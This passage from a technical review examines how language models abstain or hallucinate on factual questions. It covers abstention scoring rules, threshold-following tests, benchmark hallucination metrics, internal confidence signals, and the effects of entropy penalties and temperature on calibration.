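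Kalai and colleagues tested their open-rubric proposal in February 2026 on four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no information about scoring and then with a note stating how much credit an abstention would earn. They wanted to know whether a developer who goes by test scores would adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. In this safeguard, the model answers twice and judges whether its answers are consistent. The program releases the first answer if they are and replies "I don't know" if they aren't.

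Each cell gives the score without the safeguard, then the score with it.

| | Hidden rubric, $L=0$ | Hidden rubric, $L=1$ | Stated rubric, $L=0$ | Stated rubric, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

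With a hidden rubric, both columns are scores for the same answers, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions and its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a stated rubric, the safeguard raised every score in the table, including accuracy.

At $L = 0$, errors carry no penalty and abstaining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gain in accuracy in that column therefore comes from comparing two attempts with one. A hidden penalty of 1 was also enough to favor the safeguard in all four models. Stating the rubric lets testers ask the same model for guesses in one test and for caution in another. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for a best guess,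 so ordinary accuracy had understated what it knew.

With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, so more than a quarter of their answers were wrong at $L = 3$ and more than a tenth at $L = 9$.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

The wording of the prompt can also raise abstention. Moon tested this on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using versions from three post-training stages of each, for twelve versions in total. The prompts stated the rule of Kalai and colleagues at several thresholds, and some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates on 500 short factual questions, for the average of the twelve versions and for four individual models.

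| | No added line: $t=0.5$ | $0.75$ | $0.9$ | Added line: $t=0.5$ | $0.75$ | $0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 23% | 25% | 24% | 39% | 41% | 39% |

At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Someone who tested only at 0.75 could easily conclude from the 91% that the model was adjusting its abstention to the threshold. The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

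Abstention didn't rise with the threshold without the line either, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four models that had plenty of room to abstain more, including Qwen3-14B and Granite. So the lack of a rise is probably not only because the model was already abstaining on 93% of questions. Other changes of wording had larger effects. Without the line, two paraphrases of the rule at $t = 0.75$ produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a sentence that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold produced 55%.

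A stricter check compares a model's responses to the same question at different thresholds. If its confidence in an answer stays the same, a model that declines at a low threshold should also decline at any higher one. Without the added line, the models violated this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so these reversals don't prove that the model ignored the rule.

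A model could fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each model its own answer along with an invented probability that the answer was correct, then asked whether to give it. On Moon's measure of response to the threshold, a model that applied the rule exactly would score 1, and one whose decisions didn't depend on the threshold would score 0. The average score was 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold, so a model that can partly apply a threshold to a stated probability evidently may not apply it to its own answers.

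Training on thresholds helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. Asking for a reply of a few words raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for a short reply still made it answer many questions it would otherwise have declined.

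Kumaran and colleagues found a clearer response in a larger model. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than $T$ percent confident, with $T$ running from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as $T$ rose. Apart from a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

$$T_{50} \approx 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

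where $c$ is the rescaled probability of its answer in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = c$. With $c = 80$, GPT-4o's value is 46, so it already declined half of such questions at a threshold far below its confidence. The formula gives a value below $c$ at every possible confidence, which means that GPT-4o was always too cautious by this measure.

The same prompt hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until $T$ reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at $T = 100$. Their result therefore shows only that Gemma can respond to a threshold when the prompt is well chosen. Moon's models were mostly smaller and had to write their own answers, and either difference could explain why they responded less to the threshold than GPT-4o did.

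### How models react to extreme payoffs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a longer prompt with three parts. It asks the model to state its confidence, announces the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and lists five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one $-\beta$ and an abstention $\gamma$, answering pays when

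$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Their standard payoffs are 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.70. They also tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA after telling it that the payoffs were extreme. This test apparently left out the five principles, since its results for the standard payoffs match those of the version without them.

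| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | none | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini, though it should have made the model decline nearly everything. A larger reward for abstaining did change its behavior, but less than it should have. When an abstention earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, a model that maximizes its score never answers, yet GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of its right answers. It seems to treat the reward as general encouragement to abstain rather than use its size to calculate the best choice. Under Moon's rule, which also rewards abstaining, a larger reward made no difference. Moon suggests that the two results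 are consistent if what matters is whether abstaining earns anything at all.

### Whether the model declines the right questions

To find out what a model would have answered, Zong and colleagues ask it for a best guess after every abstention. They then count the share of wrong answers that the model had withheld and the share of right answers that it had given, and combine them:

$$J = \text{wrong answers withheld} + \text{right answers given} - 1$$

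A model that abstains at random on 60% of questions withholds 60% of its wrong answers and gives 40% of its right ones, so $J$ is 0. $J$ is also 0 for random abstention at any other rate, and it is 1 for a model that withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

The next table compares the full I-CALM prompt with two alternatives on PopQA. One tells the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. The other ranks answers by stated confidence and releases the highest-ranked ones until coverage matches I-CALM's.

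| | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong withheld | Right given | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cutoff | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cutoff | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.33 |
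| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence cutoff | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.49 |

When allowed to say "I don't know", Llama 3 8B has its lowest selective risk because it answers almost no questions, and its $J$ is close to zero.

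Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved $J$ by 28.7% on average over the confidence cutoff. $J$ rose by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini but fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini, so a developer using GPT-5 mini would do better with the plain cutoff. All three parts of the prompt still contributed. Without the request for confidence, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 25% and its $J$ to 0.30, and without the announced payoffs its $J$ was 0.33.

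$J$ also weights the two shares equally, whatever the penalty for an error. At $L = 3$, GPT-5 mini's utility is 0.03 with the "I don't know" prompt, −0.24 with I-CALM and −0.16 with the cutoff. The "I don't know" prompt has the lowest $J$ of the three methods and is the only one that beats always abstaining at that penalty.

GPT-4o was also poor at choosing when to abstain when Kumaran and colleagues offered it abstention as a fifth option. They told the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

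| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | |
| Option to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-4o's abstentions gave up about 34 right answers and avoided 23 wrong ones, which raises its score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 points. Its accuracy was just 69.1% on the questions it answered, compared with 63.7% on all questions. Its rescaled probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had used them to choose the same number of questions, starting with the most probable answers, its accuracy would have been about 94%, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. Low confidence only weakly predicted which questions GPT-4o declined.

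Moon made a similar comparison by applying a threshold outside the model. The program recalibrated P(True) using answers to the test questions themselves and released an answer when the recalibrated value exceeded $t$. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$. The table below shows the gain over always abstaining, averaged over the twelve models.

| $t$ | Coverage, added line | Coverage, outside threshold | Gain, added line | Gain, outside threshold | Gain, perfect selection |
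|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The outside threshold did clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it released more answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Perfect selection would have gained far more in every row, so neither method comes close to declining only the wrong answers.

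However, the outside threshold needs labels from the same kind of question. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, it failed, scoring 0.071 below the added line at $t = 0.75$. With the datasets swapped, it was too cautious but still scored 0.104 above the added line at $t = 0.5$. A developer who can't get labels from real use should therefore prefer a calibration set that makes the model look less reliable than it is.

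### Questions that have no answer

Every question in the tests described so far has an answer. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark also used to test GracefulRL, covers questions that have none. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarize this benchmark and two similar ones in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They list questions about an unknown future and questions with false premises, missing context or vague wording. They report that even frontier models fail to abstain reliably on such questions, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes this.

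Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the cause inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, they compare two logits:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest logit among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know", and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest among all other tokens. A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

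$\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

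Strengthening either group of components mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention components up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. The two groups are also less distinct than their labels imply, because removing the "answering" components made the models answer more often.

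A small classifier that used the same components correctly determined whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of $\Delta$, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. This is the best evidence that the models contain information about unanswerable questions that they don't fully use. The gain shrank to 6.9 percentage points on two datasets that the classifier had not seen in training.

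### Confidence signals inside the model

Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B's confidence on questions that do have an answer. They compared its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not. They then used the average difference to push the activations towards high or low confidence while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any push, 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence and 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence.

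Kumaran and colleagues conclude that internal confidence drives abstention, but some of the effect follows from how they defined confidence here. They used the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option, so their direction partly contains the tendency to abstain. Pushing Gemma along that direction also did little to improve its choice of which questions to answer. When it answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%.

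They also tested whether the activations predicted errors better than the answer probabilities did. In Gemma, the activations did slightly worse, predicting right answers with an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.62 for the rescaled probabilities. If this holds for other models, a model's activations may distinguish many unanswerable questions from answerable ones and still contain no sign that a confident factual answer is false. But Gemma is weak evidence for this, because even its probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

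### AA-Omniscience and the scores of current models

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is utility at $L = 1$ multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is

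$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. The rate is therefore the share of the remaining questions that the model answered incorrectly, not the share of its answers that were wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 82 | 80% |
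| Model D | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 | 37.5% |

Model C gives far fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is more than twice as high because it guesses instead of abstaining on most of the few questions it can't answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 has a milder version of the same profile. At its highest reasoning setting, it leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. When it doesn't give a correct answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more often than it abstains.

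Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate". That is true by Artificial Analysis's definition, and Carbon can't be wrong on more than about 4% of all questions. But versions of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With a 4% hallucination rate and a net score no higher than 64, Carbon must have an accuracy of about 65% or less. It therefore answers fewer questions correctly than the Fable versions but is much better at declining to answer the rest.

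Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At $L = 1$, Fable 5.2 has a higher utility than every other company's model on the list. If it gave the same answers at $L = 9$, its utility would be 0.79 − 9 × 0.12, or −0.29, and always abstaining would be better.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. Artificial Analysis reported that LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, and that the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest in an earlier edition of the rankings. A program that never answered would have a rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with accuracy or the net score.

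OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three on any of the three measures. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led that earlier edition with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. When the benchmark began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Grok 4 had the highest accuracy then, and Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. The best score has since risen to 67 within about a year, even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

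### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

A single answer reveals little about how close the model came to abstaining. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, therefore scores the probabilities that a model gives to every option of a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". With equal weights for right and wrong answers, the Distributional Correctness Score is

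$$\text{DCS} = (p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}})(1 - p_{\text{IDK}})$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ adds up all the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.40. If one of them puts 0.59 on wrong options and 0.01 on "I don't know", it scores −0.19. If the other puts 0.21 on wrong options and 0.39 on "I don't know", it scores 0.12. Accuracy would treat them alike. CONFIDENTLY WRONG, which has no such option, scores −0.96. Burns adapted twelve existing benchmarks to this score and tested six models, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero.

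The score can reward overconfidence. If a model believes one answer has an 80% chance of being right and another 20%, and its probabilities match that belief, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.36. If it puts all its probability on the likelier answer instead, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.60. Training a model to maximize the score would therefore push its probabilities towards certainty. Burns intends the score to encourage trustworthy behavior rather than calibrated probabilities. It does reward abstaining when no answer is more likely than not to be right, but it can't replace the Brier score as a test of calibration.

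### Errors made by the grader

All the tests of written answers also need a grader, usually another language model, to decide whether each reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Moon checked 240 replies by hand and found that a language model had graded 97.1% of them correctly, compared with 83.8% for a program that looks for matching words. Abstentions caused much of the grading difficulty. Without the added line, models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies and abstained without declaring it there in another 7.7%. For three of the four model families, the word-matching program found almost no abstentions.

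High penalties make grading errors more serious. When a grader marks a right answer as wrong, the total falls by $1 + L$ points. If this happens on 3% of questions, average utility falls by 0.06 at $L = 1$ but by 0.30 at $L = 9$, which is enough to make a useful model look worse than one that never answers.

Developers' own figures can also change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The reported rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. The revision increased the reported improvement over the older model from about threefold to nearly fivefold.

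## What an entropy penalty changes and what it leaves alone

Calibrated abstention changes whether a model answers, while an entropy penalty changes the probabilities behind the answer.

### The confidence penalty and label smoothing

Ordinary training minimizes $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. This loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple of the entropy:

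$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(y) - \beta H(p)$$

They called the added term a confidence penalty, and a larger $\beta$ makes it stronger. They wanted to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They tried the penalty on tasks such as image recognition and translation.

The penalty limits how sure the model becomes. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the training text always gives the same one. The loss is then lowest at the probability $p$ that satisfies

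$$p \ln\frac{2p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

This gives 0.9999 for $\beta = 0.1$, 0.84 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.68 for $\beta = 1$, so a weak penalty hardly matters for a fact that the text states consistently. A variant costs nothing until the entropy falls below a floor $\Gamma$, and then adds $\beta(\Gamma - H)$ to the loss. (Pereyra and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, which would reward low entropy.)

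Label smoothing, a closely related method, changes the training target instead. The correct token's target drops from 1 to $1 - \gamma + \gamma/K$, and the target for each of the other $K - 1$ tokens rises from 0 to $\gamma/K$. With $K = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033.

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, show how the two are related. Both penalize the distance between the model's distribution $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every token the same probability. They measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(a\|b) = \sum_i a_i \ln(a_i/b_i)$, but in opposite directions:

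$$\text{confidence penalty: } -\ln p(y) + \beta\,\text{KL}(p\|u) \qquad \text{label smoothing: } -\ln p(y) + \beta\,\text{KL}(u\|p)$$

The first matches the earlier formula because $\text{KL}(p\|u)$ equals $\ln K - H(p)$, and $\ln K$ is a constant. The direction matters for concentrated distributions:

| | $\text{KL}(p\|u)$ | $\text{KL}(u\|p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| KNOWN | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| UNSURE | 0.02 | 0.02 |
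| CONFIDENTLY WRONG | 0.94 | 1.75 |

With three answers, the confidence penalty's divergence can't exceed $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Label smoothing's divergence grows without limit as the probability of any answer approaches zero, so the model can never give a token zero probability. Meister and colleagues consider this a drawback of label smoothing, since some continuations should never occur.

### The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning

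Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, so the entropy term has a plus sign and is called a bonus:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \alpha H(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over responses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds $\alpha$ times the average token entropy to the GRPO objective. This bonus was originally used to encourage exploration, because if a model always gives the same response, training can't reveal whether another would get a higher reward.

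The bonus also affects confidence. Suppose a model meets many questions it can't tell apart, and the first of three answers is right for 40% of them, the second for 35% and the third for 25%. Training on $-\ln p(y)$ teaches the model these frequencies, as in UNSURE. If training instead gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy is to give the first answer every time, which earns 0.40 on average, compared with 0.345 for answering in proportion to the frequencies. The probability of the first answer therefore climbs to 1, although that answer is right only 40% of the time.

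Ma and colleagues argue more generally that, without an entropy term, the optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. A model could also get the same reward by splitting its probability among several correct responses, but the reward doesn't favor this.

With the bonus, the best probability for answer $i$, which earns $r_i$ on average, is

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

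At $\alpha = 0.35$, this gives 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, almost exactly the true frequencies. But a single coefficient can't make the model's confidence right on every question. When the three answers are right 96%, 3% and 1% of the time, the same $\alpha$ gives the first answer only 0.88. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the model is overconfident on both kinds of question, giving the first answer 0.55 and 0.9998 respectively.

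The coefficient is also hard to choose. Jin and colleagues explain that entropy rises rapidly if the coefficient is too large, and the bonus has no effect if it is too small. They also use an adaptive version that applies the bonus only while entropy is below a chosen level and gradually strengthens the bonus during that time.

### Uniform flattening and the three example questions

Raising the temperature to 2 shows what higher entropy can do by itself, because it flattens every distribution by the same rule.

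| | Top answer | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNOWN | right | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| UNSURE | right | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| CONFIDENTLY WRONG | wrong | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Average | 67% right | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Average confidence falls from 0.78 to 0.65, close to the 67% of top answers that are right, so the model looks much better calibrated. But greedy decoding gives the same three answers, and the false one still has the highest confidence, so AUROC is 0 at both temperatures. A program that releases answers with a confidence above 0.80 releases KNOWN and CONFIDENTLY WRONG at $T = 1$ but only CONFIDENTLY WRONG at $T = 2$. With one sample per question, the average number of right answers falls from 1.38 at $T = 1$ to 1.26 at $T = 2$.

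With three or more options, changing the temperature can reorder some questions by confidence, because the new confidence in the top answer depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other options. That spread need not be related to whether the top answer is true.

The entropy term in the confidence penalty is just as blind to truth. Pereyra and colleagues give its gradient, from which it follows that a small training step changes the logit $z_i$ in proportion to

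$$\beta\,p_i\,(-\ln p_i - H)$$

For the right answer to KNOWN this is $-0.144\beta$, and for the false answer to CONFIDENTLY WRONG it is $-0.120\beta$, so the term lowers the logit of the right answer slightly faster. Only the other part of the loss, $-\ln p(y)$, contains information about which answer is correct, and it applies only to questions in the training data.

### Methods that penalize high entropy

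"Entropy penalty" can also mean the reverse, a penalty on high entropy. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) add entropy to the fine-tuning loss instead of subtracting it. They consider problems with several correct solutions, only one of which is in the training data.

In their counterexample to ordinary training, answers 1 and 2 are both right and answer 3 is wrong. Model U gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Model V gives 5/8 to whichever right answer the data contains, 1/8 to the other right answer and 1/4 to the wrong one. V has the lower training loss, 0.47 against 0.69, so ordinary training selects V even though it is wrong a quarter of the time and U never is. V also has the higher entropy, 0.90 against 0.69, and adding 1.1 times the entropy to the loss is enough for training to select U instead. The argument assumes that the demonstrations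 are always correct, which is roughly true of the mathematics and programming data on which Dhanakshirur and colleagues report improvements.

Other methods treat high entropy as a sign of hallucination. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, detect hallucinations from the mean and maximum of an answer's token entropies, and tested this on ten models. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, turn a similar signal into a training reward. They express each token's entropy as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for that text, and add

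$$R_{\text{entropy}} = -\max(0,\; z_{\max} - 1.5)$$

If four tokens have an entropy of 0.15 and a fifth has 1.08, the fifth has a z-score of 2 and the text loses half a point. If all five have an entropy of 0.15, roughly that of CONFIDENTLY WRONG, there is no spike and the text loses nothing. Zou and colleagues tested a very small model that solved 34 of 100 mathematics problems before training and 37 after, a difference well within chance. The reward also depended on stated confidence and correct formatting.

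*DEEPO* (2026) works on models that answer questions about images. It treats high semantic entropy as a sign of guessing and adds expert guidance during training when it occurs. The trained model has lower semantic entropy, but that alone doesn't prove it guesses less, because a model that repeats the same guess also has low entropy.

CoCoA, a decoding method, is often a better fit for this group in spirit than in detail. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, have the model draft several continuations and measure how much each one's internal representation changes between the middle layers. In one version, a continuation $S$ with disagreement $D(S)$ gets the score

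$$\ln p(S)\,[1 + \alpha D(S)]$$

The logarithm is negative, so disagreement lowers the score, most of all for improbable continuations. Surprisal is $-\ln p(S)$, and entropy is its average. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this version raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 12 points over greedy decoding with Llama 3.1 8B.

CoCoA compares drafts only where the second most probable token has at least a set fraction of the first one's probability. In CONFIDENTLY WRONG, the true answer has about 2% of the false answer's probability. If the fraction is set higher than that, the decoder takes the false answer without comparing drafts.

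Penalizing high entropy and penalizing low entropy can both be reasonable because they address different errors. A sampled answer to UNSURE is wrong 60% of the time, and a penalty on high entropy can reduce that if a demonstration or a checker moves probability toward the right answer. Without such guidance, lowering entropy just makes the model more likely to give its leading guess. For instance, sharpening CONFIDENTLY WRONG with a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the false answer from 0.97 to 0.9995. A penalty on low entropy works against this kind of error.

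### Tokens, wordings and meanings

Developers usually compute the entropy in these penalties at each token position, given the preceding tokens in the training text. Computing it over whole answers would require a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts. Meister and colleagues describe the per-token calculation as an approximation to the entropy of the full text.

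Even the entropy of full texts counts different wordings as different outcomes. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Canada. If the model answers "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa", the entropy over wordings is 1.10 and the entropy over meanings is zero. If it answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto", the two entropies are 1.39 and 1.04.

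A model can therefore raise its token entropy by varying its phrasing while stating the same falsehood every time. But penalizing high token entropy can discourage harmless variety. For example, *CrossHallu* (2026) found that high entropy in Arabic may reflect the language's many word forms instead of an error.

### High entropy and correct entropy

A model can also have too much entropy. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study whether a model's entropy matches how well it predicts real text. A model is entropy calibrated if

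$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p}[-\ln p(\hat{y})] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[-\ln p(y)]$$

The left side is the model's entropy, averaged over text $\hat{y}$ that it generates. The right side is its log loss on text $y$ from the real distribution $p^*$. If entropy is below log loss, the model is overconfident.

For the three example questions, let the right answers stand for the real text.

| | Average entropy | Average log loss | KNOWN, right answer | CONFIDENTLY WRONG, false answer |
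|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| $T = 4.5$ | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

At a temperature of 4.5, the model is entropy calibrated but still more confident in the false answer than in either right one. As Cao and colleagues point out, entropy calibration compares only averages, so a model can achieve it by being underconfident in some answers and overconfident in others.

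Cao and colleagues measured entropy calibration by having models with up to 72 billion parameters continue encyclopedia articles, stories and programs. In base models, entropy began near the log loss and rose above it as the text grew longer. They attribute this to errors that start accumulating when the model generates a token it has rarely seen. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) also explains how a model that is accurate at each step can drift far from the correct entropy over a long text.

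Larger models were hardly better on articles and stories. Instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised log loss, and left the largest models with too little entropy. A penalty on low entropy would therefore worsen the long texts of base models but could help a large post-trained model. These measurements come from long continuations, though, and entropy on short factual questions could be quite different.

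### The steps from higher entropy to fewer confident errors

The argument for penalizing low entropy has to get through five steps.

1. **Post-training leaves models more confident than their accuracy justifies.** Huang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both measured this.
2. **A penalty during training also raises entropy on new questions.** This needs experimental support, since the formulas cover only the training examples.
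3. **The extra entropy spreads over meanings and not just wordings.** This also needs support, because the usual penalties act on tokens.
4. **Entropy rises more when the model is wrong than when it is right.** No formula above implies this, and uniform flattening doesn't achieve it.
5. **Something uses the extra uncertainty.** Greedy decoding ignores it unless the most probable token changes, so the system needs a confidence threshold or a comparison of samples.

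The fourth step is the hardest, but an entropy penalty during training might achieve it where a higher temperature can't. The model uses the same weights for every question, so the penalty changes what it learns from each example. Answers that many examples support might keep more of their probability under the penalty than guesses do.

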